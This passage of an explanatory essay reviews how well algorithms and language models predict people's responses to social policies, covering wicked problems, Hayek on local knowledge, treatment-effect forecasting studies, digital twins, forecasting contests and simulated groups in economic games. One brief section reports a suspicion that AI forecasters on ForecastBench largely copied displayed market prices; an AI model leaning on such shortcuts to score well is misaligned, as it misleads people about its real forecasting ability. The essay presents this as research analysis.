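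An algorithm that ranks people by treatment effect has this problem because its data do. If it were fitted to an ordinary trial of job counselling, it would favour the people who gain most, including those who gain by taking a job that someone else would have got. Reminding students to renew a college grant, as in the New York trial, does less harm of this kind unless the grants run out. Human counsellors are no better able to see the harm, because they meet the client who was hired but not the applicant who came second. An agency with many separate places to experiment in can correct the estimates with a two-level experiment like the French one.

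### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in 1973 that such decisions differ in kind from the problems engineers solve. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, they called a problem "tame" if, like a chess puzzle or an equation, it can be stated clearly and people can tell when they have solved it. They called social policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and listed ten features of such problems, several of which closely fit the Boston case.

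A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because each way of stating it already favours some solutions. If Boston's problem was tired teenagers, the answer was to change school start times, but if it was a shortage of buses or affordable after-school care, the answer was more money. The optimiser could search every combination of start times, but paying for childcare was not one of its options. Answers to wicked problems are also better or worse rather than true or false, and there is no final test of them because their consequences keep spreading. Nor can an attempt be fully undone, since a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then put everything back.

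Rittel and Webber were criticising professional planners, so their argument doesn't favour human experts over software. They favoured a process in which the people affected argue about what the problem is while they look for a solution. Some parts of a social problem are also less wicked than others. Drawing bus routes for a fixed timetable is nearly tame, which is why the first Boston algorithm did so well. San Francisco's spreadsheet made the rest somewhat tamer by letting officials catch some of their mistakes before they acted, though families still had to live with the final choice.

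### Hayek and the knowledge that nobody can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek had doubted central planners for a different reason. He argued that they could never have the information they needed. He was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who believed that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Much of that information consists of short-lived local facts, such as a ship about to sail half empty, which are useful only to someone on the spot. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but can't put it into words.

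Boston's families had a lot of such knowledge. But Hayek proposed markets, rather than wiser officials, as the alternative to planners. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users cut back without needing to know why. School start times have no price, so a human committee lacks the families' knowledge just as an algorithm does. Boston's families shared what they knew through a petition and at angry meetings, which favour people with the time to attend.

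Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into records that can be used elsewhere, for example by learning an expert's habits from transcripts of their work. It can also process far more of those records than a person could. A modern supermarket chain may know more about a neighbourhood's taste in ice cream than the local shopkeeper does.

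They express this in a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort. Let $\alpha$ be the value of that effort when the manager works alone, as a fraction of its value when the manager works with headquarters. The part of a manager's incentive that depends on who owns the business assets is proportional to $\lambda/6$ under central ownership and to $1/6+\alpha/2$ under local ownership. Headquarters' own incentive is never weaker under central ownership, so centralising is better for the firm whenever

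$$\lambda>1+3\alpha$$

If a manager alone could achieve 20 per cent of the value, joint direction has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive. When headquarters can't obtain the managers' knowledge, it can't achieve this gain at all, and local ownership is better, as Hayek thought. With $N$ managers and a headquarters able to process information about only $K$ of their sites, the condition becomes

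$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\alpha\right)$$

For ten sites and the same $\alpha$, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them and about 1.2 if it can handle all ten. Better AI raises $K$, which strengthens the case for letting headquarters decide.

The algebra shows only what follows if AI makes local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge may not transfer, including the social signals people read in one another's faces and knowledge of the many rare situations with little data, but they expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. A three-year-old with a feeding tube and a nurse is one of those rare situations. The model is even harder to apply to a school district, because a firm's output has a market value, while the district's critics disagreed about what a good timetable was.

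Avi Goldfarb doubts that AI will centralize decisions. In his comment on the paper, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that head offices have tacit knowledge too. A restaurant chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its branches do is already written in a manual. AI could give a single restaurant owner the skills of head office and make head office less necessary. Something similar could happen in a city. In 2017 only the district and its MIT advisers could work out whether a gentler timetable was affordable. Parents with a capable AI system and the bus data could propose their own timetable.

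Knowledge can be pooled only if somebody already has it. Hayek argued in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, that competition reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know. Many Boston parents probably had no settled view on a 1:55 p.m. finish until they saw it listed beside their own school's name and started calling around for childcare. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few people had thought about the link between school hours and teenagers' sleep before the district commissioned the algorithm. A survey in 2016 could not have collected opinions that people had not yet formed, however well a machine analysed the answers.

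This objection is strong against a planner who gathers information once and then optimises, but weaker against a tool that shows people proposals and revises them. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested such a tool on a reduced version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times for each, giving 59,049 timetables. Language models played principals, parents and other interested people, expressing in ordinary speech preferences that the researchers had written as formulas. A second language model, connected to optimisation software, tried to find the timetable each simulated person would like best. It succeeded 17 per cent of the time when the person tried to explain everything in one message, and 65 per cent of the time when they had a full conversation.

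So a single statement, which is roughly what a survey collects, captures even fully formed preferences poorly. But the researchers fixed those preferences before each conversation, so the experiment can't show whether talking to such a tool would help real parents work out what they want. Each simulated person also dealt with the tool alone, whereas the parents in Boston were talking to one another, and their petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures in under two weeks.

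## How well language models predict people's reactions

Before adopting a new timetable, a school district could ask a language model to predict how families will respond. Researchers have compared models' predictions with what people did in experiments, and the results vary a great deal with the model, the question and the measure of success.

### Asking for a result and simulating the participants

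Suppose health officials want to know how much a payment of 200 Swedish kronor would raise the vaccination rate. They could use direct forecasting, which means describing the planned trial to a language model and asking for the expected rise in percentage points, usually with a range. The description includes who will take part, what the payment is for and when the officials will count vaccinations. The model can draw on anything it has learned about similar trials, including how small their effects tend to be.

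The other method is to simulate the participants, without asking the model about the trial as a whole:

1. Write a short profile of each participant.
2. Add the offer of money to the profiles in one group and leave it out of the others.
3. Ask the model how each person would answer or act.
4. Average the answers in each group and subtract.

If $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer for person $i$, and $n_1$ people get the offer while $n_0$ do not, the predicted treatment effect is

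$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{offer}}\hat y_i-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{no offer}}\hat y_i$$

For example, if the simulated people who receive the offer have an average 46 per cent chance of getting vaccinated and the others have a 41 per cent chance, the predicted effect is five percentage points.

Profiles can be detailed. One that Li and Ji (2026) used in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* describes a college-educated, 39-year-old American man. He rates his social conservatism at 87 out of 100, owns a freezer and a vacuum cleaner, and thinks that 51 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate.

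### Seventy American survey experiments

In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested simulated participants against 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In such experiments, people typically read a message and then answer questions. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar's team told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as a representative set of Americans would under each condition, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

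The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people. GPT-4's training data might have included some of the published results, so the team separately checked studies that had not been published or posted before that data ended, and the correlation remained high. It was lower in a second collection of 15 "megastudies", which each compare many interventions at once, but pooled expert forecasts did about as well on those.

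GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. According to the economist Steve Bickley, its estimates were around twice as big as the real results. A correlation does not reveal this error, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. The squared error does reveal it. If the real effect is $\tau$ and the forecast is $2\tau$, then

$$(2\tau-\tau)^2=\tau^2=(0-\tau)^2$$

so a forecaster who doubles every effect does exactly as badly as one who predicts that nothing works. Officials choosing between two messages could still use the doubled forecasts, since the better message would still rank first. To decide whether either message was worth its cost, they would have to halve the forecasts, and that works only if the exaggeration is similar for the kind of programme they have in mind. Bickley adds that a combination of model and human forecasts was more accurate than either alone.

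One likely cause of the exaggeration is that simulated people resemble one another too closely. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of people's answers, so that they can compare studies with different scales:

$$d=\frac{\bar y_1-\bar y_0}{s}$$

Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 50 to 52 on a 100-point scale. If real people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, the effect size $d$ is 0.10. If simulated answers shift by the same two points but have a standard deviation of only 8, $d$ is 0.25. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) attributes the lack of variety in simulated answers to the training that makes chat models follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

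The same paper introduces Chiron, a model built to predict human behaviour. On studies outside its training, Chiron's average error in $d$ was 0.22, compared with at least 0.80 for four general-purpose models. Chiron also correctly identified 14 interventions that had no effect, while the general-purpose models identified between two and five. However, it detected only 20 of the real effects, compared with about 30 for the other models.

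Simulated opinion polls have a similar fault. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) is sceptical of the whole practice, but he distinguishes measuring what people think from predicting something countable, such as votes. A forecaster can predict an election without talking to anyone, so a model that imitates voters badly might still predict their votes well.

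### Economics experiments first published in 2026

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models forecast effects directly, without simulating people. She collected the registered plans of 39 studies whose results first became public in 2026, on subjects such as help for job seekers, AI tutoring, HIV medication and property-tax appeals. One language model drafted forecasting questions from the plans and another checked them. The forecasting models then received the plans and questions, without web access, and gave an expected value and a range for each effect. One question was how much a group of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something.

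To avoid testing the models on results in their training data, Vivalt had each one forecast only results released after that data ended. She also excluded any study with signs of earlier disclosure. She left out the child-protection trial by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo because one of them had described a finding in the media that might have come from the trial.

The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than three percentage points for an outcome that half of people reach, such as passing a test.

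Part of any forecast's error comes from the trial, because a measured effect is itself an estimate. If a trial's standard error is 0.08, even a forecast of the exact true effect will have an expected squared error of 0.08², or 0.0064. Where she could, Vivalt therefore subtracted this amount:

$$\text{adjusted error}=(f-\hat\tau)^2-SE^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $\hat\tau$ is the measured effect and $SE$ is its standard error. The table shows average squared errors for papers released since May. The second column covers fewer questions because some papers did not report standard errors.

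| Forecast | Squared error | After subtracting sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| No effect in any study | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |

After the adjustment, Astra's squared error was 62 per cent lower than the error from predicting no effect and 55 per cent lower than the error from predicting the average. The typical (root-mean-square) effect was about 0.20 standard deviations, and Astra's typical error was about 0.12. Its forecasts therefore contained a lot of information, but its errors were still large compared with the effects.

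Astra's forecasts exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4's had. When Astra's forecast was higher by 0.10, the measured effect was higher by 0.086 on average. The models' ranges were also fairly reliable. Each range was meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was between 75 and 83 per cent for five of the six models in the study, but 65 per cent for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so an official can treat a wide range as a warning that the forecast may be less accurate.

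A few papers account for much of the total error, so an official who wants a forecast for one programme will probably get one that is close, with some chance of one that is badly wrong. The comparison does not depend on any single paper, since leaving out any one of them puts Astra's squared error between 0.018 and 0.022.

Without a model, someone might rely on the average result of earlier studies of similar programmes. In an older collection of evaluations of development programmes, Vivalt found that this method had a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. However, the effects in that collection were larger than those in the new papers, and once she rescaled them to match, Astra's advantage was no longer statistically clear. She did not ask human experts to forecast the same results, so her study does not show that the models would predict them better than experts.

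Her sample probably favours the models, because she selected studies with detailed plans, and studies with longer plans were easier to forecast. Of the 14,103 questions drawn from those plans, only 1,459 passed every check. Most of the others failed because the papers had no clear matching result.

The experiments also limit what the forecasts can show. Of the 39 studies, 37 were randomised, and randomised trials seldom measure how a society responds once a policy applies to everyone. Even a perfect forecast of a job-counselling trial would leave out people who lost a vacancy to someone with a counsellor, because the trial leaves them out. The other two studies looked at policies on a larger scale: school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits.

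### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Li and Ji asked whether simulated people who give realistic answers also show how much an intervention changes those answers. They used data from an international experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 participants in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions about climate change or to none. One intervention explained the scientific consensus, and another had people write a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, meaning work participants did to have up to eight trees planted.

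Li and Ji simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models that are much less capable than the ones Vivalt tested. They also fitted two ordinary regressions to the same background facts. With every outcome on a 100-point scale, the language models missed a person's answer by 24 to 26 points on average, and the regressions by 23 to 24. The gap was wider for treatment effects, which the language models missed by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4.

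This comparison put the language models at a disadvantage, because Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each intervention, using the answers of people who had received it. The regressions were therefore based on data that already reflected the intervention's effect, and they could not have forecast the effect of an untried one. The measured effects were also imprecise. The average country had only about 80 people in each condition, so part of the error for both the language models and the regressions is due to chance.

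The results do show that realism is a poor test of accuracy, and some simple algebra explains why. Let $b_1$ be a model's average error among people who received the intervention and $b_0$ its average error among those who did not. The error in the treatment effect is

$$\hat\tau-\tau=b_1-b_0$$

If a model overstates support by 20 points in both groups, it still gets the effect exactly right, because the effect is the difference between the groups and the errors cancel. If it instead overstates support by 3 points in one group and understates it by 3 in the other, its estimate of the effect is off by 6 points, even though its estimate for each group is much closer to the true figure.

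An institution that chooses a prompt because its answers look realistic could easily pick one that predicts a policy's effect less accurately. Li and Ji selected two ways of improving the prompts by testing them only on people who had received no intervention, since anyone planning a new policy has only that kind of data. One prompt added the real answers of six similar people. It gave the most realistic answers in all three models, but the error in the predicted effect rose in eight of nine cases. For action, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The other prompt told the model to work out a person's values and beliefs before predicting their answers. It lowered the error in eight of nine cases, although the answers were not consistently more realistic.

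Errors were largest for action. GPT overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.39 among its simulated people, but only 0.11 among the real participants. This overstatement can't fully explain the errors, because the prompt about values and beliefs raised the correlation to 0.75 and still made the simulated effects more accurate. When the researchers reversed the argument of an intervention, the simulated effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the effects on action followed no consistent pattern.

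This is a serious weakness for social decisions, where institutions mostly need to predict behaviour. A child-protection agency, for example, cares more about whether a mother keeps taking her child to the clinic than about what she thinks of its investigator.

Simulations also did badly when compared with official vaccination records. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used two trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. In the Swedish data set aside for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, but the published result may have been in its training data.

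The researchers then trained the four models on a pilot sample of a fifth of the participants in each trial. The predicted vaccination rates became much more realistic, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced chance differences in the pilot. In both countries, Batistoni and colleagues could not distinguish the trained models' accuracy from the accuracy of predicting no effect.

Vivalt's studies also included behaviour, such as taking medication and making purchases, so poor forecasts of behaviour are not inevitable. Her models were newer and larger, she asked them for the effect directly, and the interventions were different, so nobody can tell from these studies which difference improved the forecasts. A useful next experiment would be to test both methods on the climate interventions using current models.

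### Copies of individual people

An official often needs to predict how one person will respond, such as whether a particular father will accept help. Some researchers have tried to build a "digital twin", a simulated participant based on extensive information about a real individual. In 2024 Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from interviews. When the researchers added survey data, the twins reproduced people's answers to a long-running American survey 86 per cent as often as people repeated their own earlier answers.

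*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that figure and then examines another set of twins, built from 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers had held back some answers, which these twins predicted with 72 per cent accuracy. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 psychology experiments in which both the people and their twins had taken part.

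In one experiment, changing the framing of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins' average effect was roughly right. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their own twin's answer was 0.003. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on sunk costs (money already spent), the twins' answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's answers.

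A simulation can predict the average effect correctly even if it gets every individual wrong. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people who saw the same version would leave the average effect unchanged, although each person would then have a stranger's answer. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a linear prediction explains, is less than 0.1 per cent for the median experiment and about 7 per cent for the best one.

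The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5.4, on a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other. Newer models and richer profiles improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need. Gupta (2026) also reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they copy.

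It may be unfair to expect more from these experiments, because many of them test quirks of reasoning that have no obvious link with a person's background. A family's earlier dealings with an agency could be more useful for predicting whether it will accept help. In the Swedish vaccination trial, people's answers to four questions about their attitudes to vaccines did help to predict who would get vaccinated. The language models trained on the pilot used these answers successfully, but a simple regression on the same answers did just as well.

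### Forecasting contests and superforecasters

Researchers can also test forecasters on events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a benchmark called ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have outstanding records on such questions. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are.

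In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions, which often concern one-off events. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

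Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters usually discuss and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

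Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, which ForecastBench shows to participants. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get on the market questions by submitting the displayed price unchanged. On this scale, always answering "50 per cent" scores 50.

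| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was clearly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The human forecasters had also seen the prices, so copying the prices does not explain how Cassi matched them. But both Cassi and the humans could start from a crowd's judgement in the form of a market price, which a school district planning a new timetable does not have.

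Contests that use current human forecasts avoid the problem of an old baseline. Good Judgment noted that professionals had beaten AI systems "by a large margin" in contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, but that lead has since almost disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual system. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds such systems.

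Many contest questions depend on human decisions, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates. But this kind of contest can only check predictions of what will happen, and a district wants to know what difference its timetable would make.

### Which claims about prediction survive

Language models have predicted people's average responses to interventions whose results could not have been in their training data. These predictions were much more accurate than assuming no effect or an average effect. In American survey experiments, a 2023 model was as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

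The narrower claim that models cannot predict how one person will differ from others in the same situation has held up better. But the evidence comes mostly from older models and psychology experiments, and it doesn't include the most relevant comparison, which is with a caseworker who has met the family.

The argument against substitution depends most on a claim about how people react to one another, which these studies hardly test. Vivalt's forecasts concern average effects, mostly on people in a trial. In Boston, families compared their new school hours, started a petition and brought down the plan within weeks. A forecast of how each household would feel about its own start time could have been accurate without predicting any of that. Researchers could test models on such responses by asking them to forecast the losses of people without counselling in an experiment like the French job-search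 one. The results would have to be unpublished, since current models' training data probably includes accounts of the French experiment.

Direct forecasts also cover only the outcomes that someone thinks to ask about. Vivalt's questions came from plans in which researchers had already named the outcomes they would measure. Boston's officials had thought about sleep, bus costs and fairness between racial groups, so they would probably have asked a model to forecast those. A language model could have suggested adding childcare and parents' working hours, but the studies here did not test whether models can find outcomes that planners overlook.

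## How well simulated groups reproduce human interaction

Researchers try to predict how people will react to one another by having simulated participants respond to each other. In principle, these interactions could produce a petition or boycott that no one had thought to ask about.

### Building a simulated group

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, built simulated groups to copy experiments in which people discussed foreign policy in an online chatroom. Their procedure has five steps:

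1. Write each participant a profile from a real person's survey answers about age, politics, personality and attitude to risk.
2. Tell each participant the problem and their role, such as leader or adviser.
3. In every round, show all participants the discussion so far and ask each for a message or a pass. This record is the group's shared memory.
4. End the discussion when the participants agree or signal that they have finished.
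5. Ask each participant privately for a decision. The group's decision is the median answer or, if it has a leader, the leader's answer.

Many simulations use a game instead of a discussion, because researchers can compare the results with decades of experiments on people. In one version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points a round and choose how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player, so player $i$, who contributes $c_i$, ends the round with

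$$20-c_i+0.4\sum_j c_j$$

Each player gets 32 points if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all 20 points while the other three contribute everything gets 44.

People usually contribute about half their points at first and less as the game goes on. One explanation is that many of them give only if others do, and slightly less than the others gave. Suppose each player contributes $k$ times the previous round's average. If the average starts at $c_1$, then by round ten it is

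$$c_{10}=c_1k^9$$

Contributions that start at 50 per cent fall to 7 per cent if $k$ is 0.8, stay at 50 per cent if $k$ is 1, and rise to 78 per cent if $k$ is 1.05. The three groups start identically, so asking only about the first round would not reveal the difference between them. A simulation has to get people's responses to one another right, and even a small error in those responses grows with every round.

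### Five games with known human results

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, introduced a benchmark called SILICA and ran 12 language models through it. All 12 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Besides the public goods game, SILICA has four others:

- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying the other.
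- In a set of bargaining games, players divide money. The best known is the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing.
- In the 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player.
- In the naming game, 24 players meet in random pairs, and each proposes a name from a list of ten. The question is whether the whole group settles on one name.

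The table compares some of the results with those of human players. For contributions and offers, Bin Tareaf counted a model as a match only if its average was clearly within a margin set before the runs, such as ten percentage points for contributions.

| Behaviour | Human result | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| First-round contribution to the pool | 50% of points | 8 of 11 |
| Last-round contribution to the pool | 15% of points | 0 of 11 |
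| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% of rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 40% of the total | 1 of 12 |
| Group settles on one name | Always | 10 of 12 |

Most models started the public goods game as people do, but none finished it that way. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change, and one fell from 15 per cent to nothing. When players followed a simple rule of contributing according to what others gave, contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent. This result is unsurprising because researchers had derived the rule from human experiments, but it shows that reproducing the decline does not take much sophistication.

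The simulations matched human behaviour less well in runs where Bin Tareaf let players spend points to take points away from one another after each round. This kind of punishment raises contributions among people, but it lowered the simulated groups' final contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, in one case by 53 percentage points. The models that spent most on punishment generally had the largest falls. An official who used such a simulation to decide whether to introduce fines could have been wrong even about whether fines would raise or lower contributions.

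SILICA also includes a test closer to the spread of a protest. Some players in the naming game stick to a new name whatever happens, and the test measures how many of them it takes to convert everyone else. In human experiments, the tipping point was between 21 and 25 per cent of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate it for seven models. It was 20 per cent for two of them and at least 30 per cent for the other five.

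### Rewording the rules and changing the payoffs

A simulation's result may come from how the researcher wrote the instructions. Bin Tareaf tested this by making two kinds of change. Some presented the same information differently, while others changed what participants were told, such as describing betrayal as exploitation. Changing what participants were told altered behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, which is not necessarily a fault, since people also react to moral language. Changing only the presentation had a significant effect in just 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of the effects were very large. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Groups simulated with another model agreed on a name in 90 per cent of runs when their profiles were written as a sentence, but in none when the profiles appeared as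 a table.

Models may also reproduce published results from their training data. The ultimatum game appears in so many publications that a model could have learned that people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf therefore changed the payoffs so that a player who rejected a share of 100 points received 40 points instead of nothing. A player who wants the most points should now reject anything below 40. Offers between 30 and 40 help show whether a model is following the published human pattern, which is to accept them, or the new payoffs, under which rejecting them earns more points.

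Only one of the 12 models switched from rejecting to accepting at 40 when given a fixed series of offers. Another rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the published human pattern but earned it fewer points. A third accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. This test shows whether a model responds to the situation it is given, as it must to simulate an untried policy. The test compares the models' choices with the most profitable ones, not with those of people playing the altered game, so it does not show that the successful model behaves like a person.

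Bin Tareaf at first misinterpreted the naming game because every player had seen the ten names in the same order. Several models agreed on a name almost at once, which suggested that they were recalling an answer rather than negotiating. When each player got a differently ordered list, five of these models still agreed, but they took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, which showed that the shared order had hidden the negotiation.

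### Larger and newer models

SILICA tested models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Only one had been trained to reason at length before answering, and it was the one that passed the ultimatum test. Bin Tareaf also switched off the optional reasoning mode of several others. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models. Within one family of models, greater size did not consistently improve the results. The larger models came closer to people in the 11–20 game, but the largest contributed nothing by the end of the public goods game.

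Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested nine open-weight models of different sizes on a prisoner's dilemma in which hundreds of players each had several neighbours. With the best model, Llama 4, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, as it did among people. The researchers had picked Llama 4 because it came closest to the human data on one network, a grid, so part of the match is due to that selection. It also followed the broad human pattern on a second network.

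Individual players were less realistic. On the grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation between individuals of 17 points. Llama 4's players averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. They also adjusted to their neighbours' behaviour differently from the way people did. That difference would matter to an institution trying to predict what happens when people learn more, or less, about what their neighbours are doing, because the outcome depends on how people adjust.

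Wording can also affect larger models. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both were told to play strategically and maximise their own payoff. Cooperation fell by 76 percentage points when the researchers wrote this instruction as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The same choice of format changed cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher using only GPT-5.2 might therefore have reported either a cooperative society or a selfish one, depending on the format, and would not have discovered the problem by using only DeepSeek.

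A simulation that runs for many rounds also needs each participant to change realistically over time. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, had models rate the engagement, creativity, trust and sense of safety of 300 fictional employees over six workdays. On average, the 34 models that finished matched the direction of known relationships, such as lower work engagement among more neurotic people, in 84 per cent of cases. They did not reproduce how one person's states vary together from day to day, and larger models were no better at this.

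GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-6 Astra, which made the best forecasts in Vivalt's study of economics experiments. Newer models may also simulate groups better, but accurate forecasts of average effects don't show that they will. A model can predict that contributions usually decline and still not produce a decline when it plays all four participants.

### Foreign-policy advisers

Zhu and colleagues compared their simulated groups with 771 human groups from a 2022 study. In the first of three tasks, groups responded to an epidemic described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. In the second, they judged whether a military incident, with or without deaths, was deliberate. In the third, they judged a proposal from either their own side or an adversary. Some groups discussed the task as equals and others advised a leader, which gives six comparisons across the three tasks.

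The simulated effect, produced with GPT-4o, had the same direction as the human effect in five of the six cases. Chance alone would produce at least five matches about 11 per cent of the time. The size of the effect differed significantly in three cases. Simulated groups also disagreed more than human groups about the epidemic and less about the other two tasks. In one discussion of the military incident, every participant focused on the words "without further information" and urged caution, so they gave little weight to the deaths.

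This comparison is an easier test of interaction than it looks, because discussion in the original study did not significantly reduce the biases that people showed when they decided alone. A simulation could therefore have reproduced the group results without its participants influencing one another, as long as it reproduced the individual results. Something like this seems to have happened, since the simulated participants rarely changed their positions in the transcripts. The study also appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model may have been trained on text about it.

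The simulation was much worse at identifying who would react. When people decided alone, personal characteristics clearly changed the effect of the wording or the facts of the case in six instances. The simulation reproduced none of these differences and showed 11 others that were not clear among people. Adding simulated answers to a sample of real ones hardly helped. With a quarter of the human data, the best way of including them reduced the average error in the estimated effects from 0.086 to 0.085.

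### Simulated stakeholders and real policies

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested simulations on real policies using PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 laws, regulations and other policies about AI, along with 711 published expert analyses. A model receives only material dated before a decision and predicts whether the policy will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether each affected group will gain or lose.

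The researchers compared a single prompt about all the groups with separate simulated participants, each representing one group, such as chipmakers. They scored predictions of gain and loss by averaging the F1 scores for each, so a model could not do well by always predicting the more common answer. On 153 policies, three models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 with the single prompt and between 0.60 and 0.65 with separate participants. The single prompt was also better at identifying who was affected. Letting the participants read one another's answers and revise their own once made almost no difference.

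Longer discussion did not help. Over 20 rounds on 20 policies, private messages lowered one model's score by 0.09 and public messages lowered it by 0.04. A debate left it unchanged, mostly because participants stuck to their first answers. Private messages also produced no consistent gain in a larger test on 151 policies.

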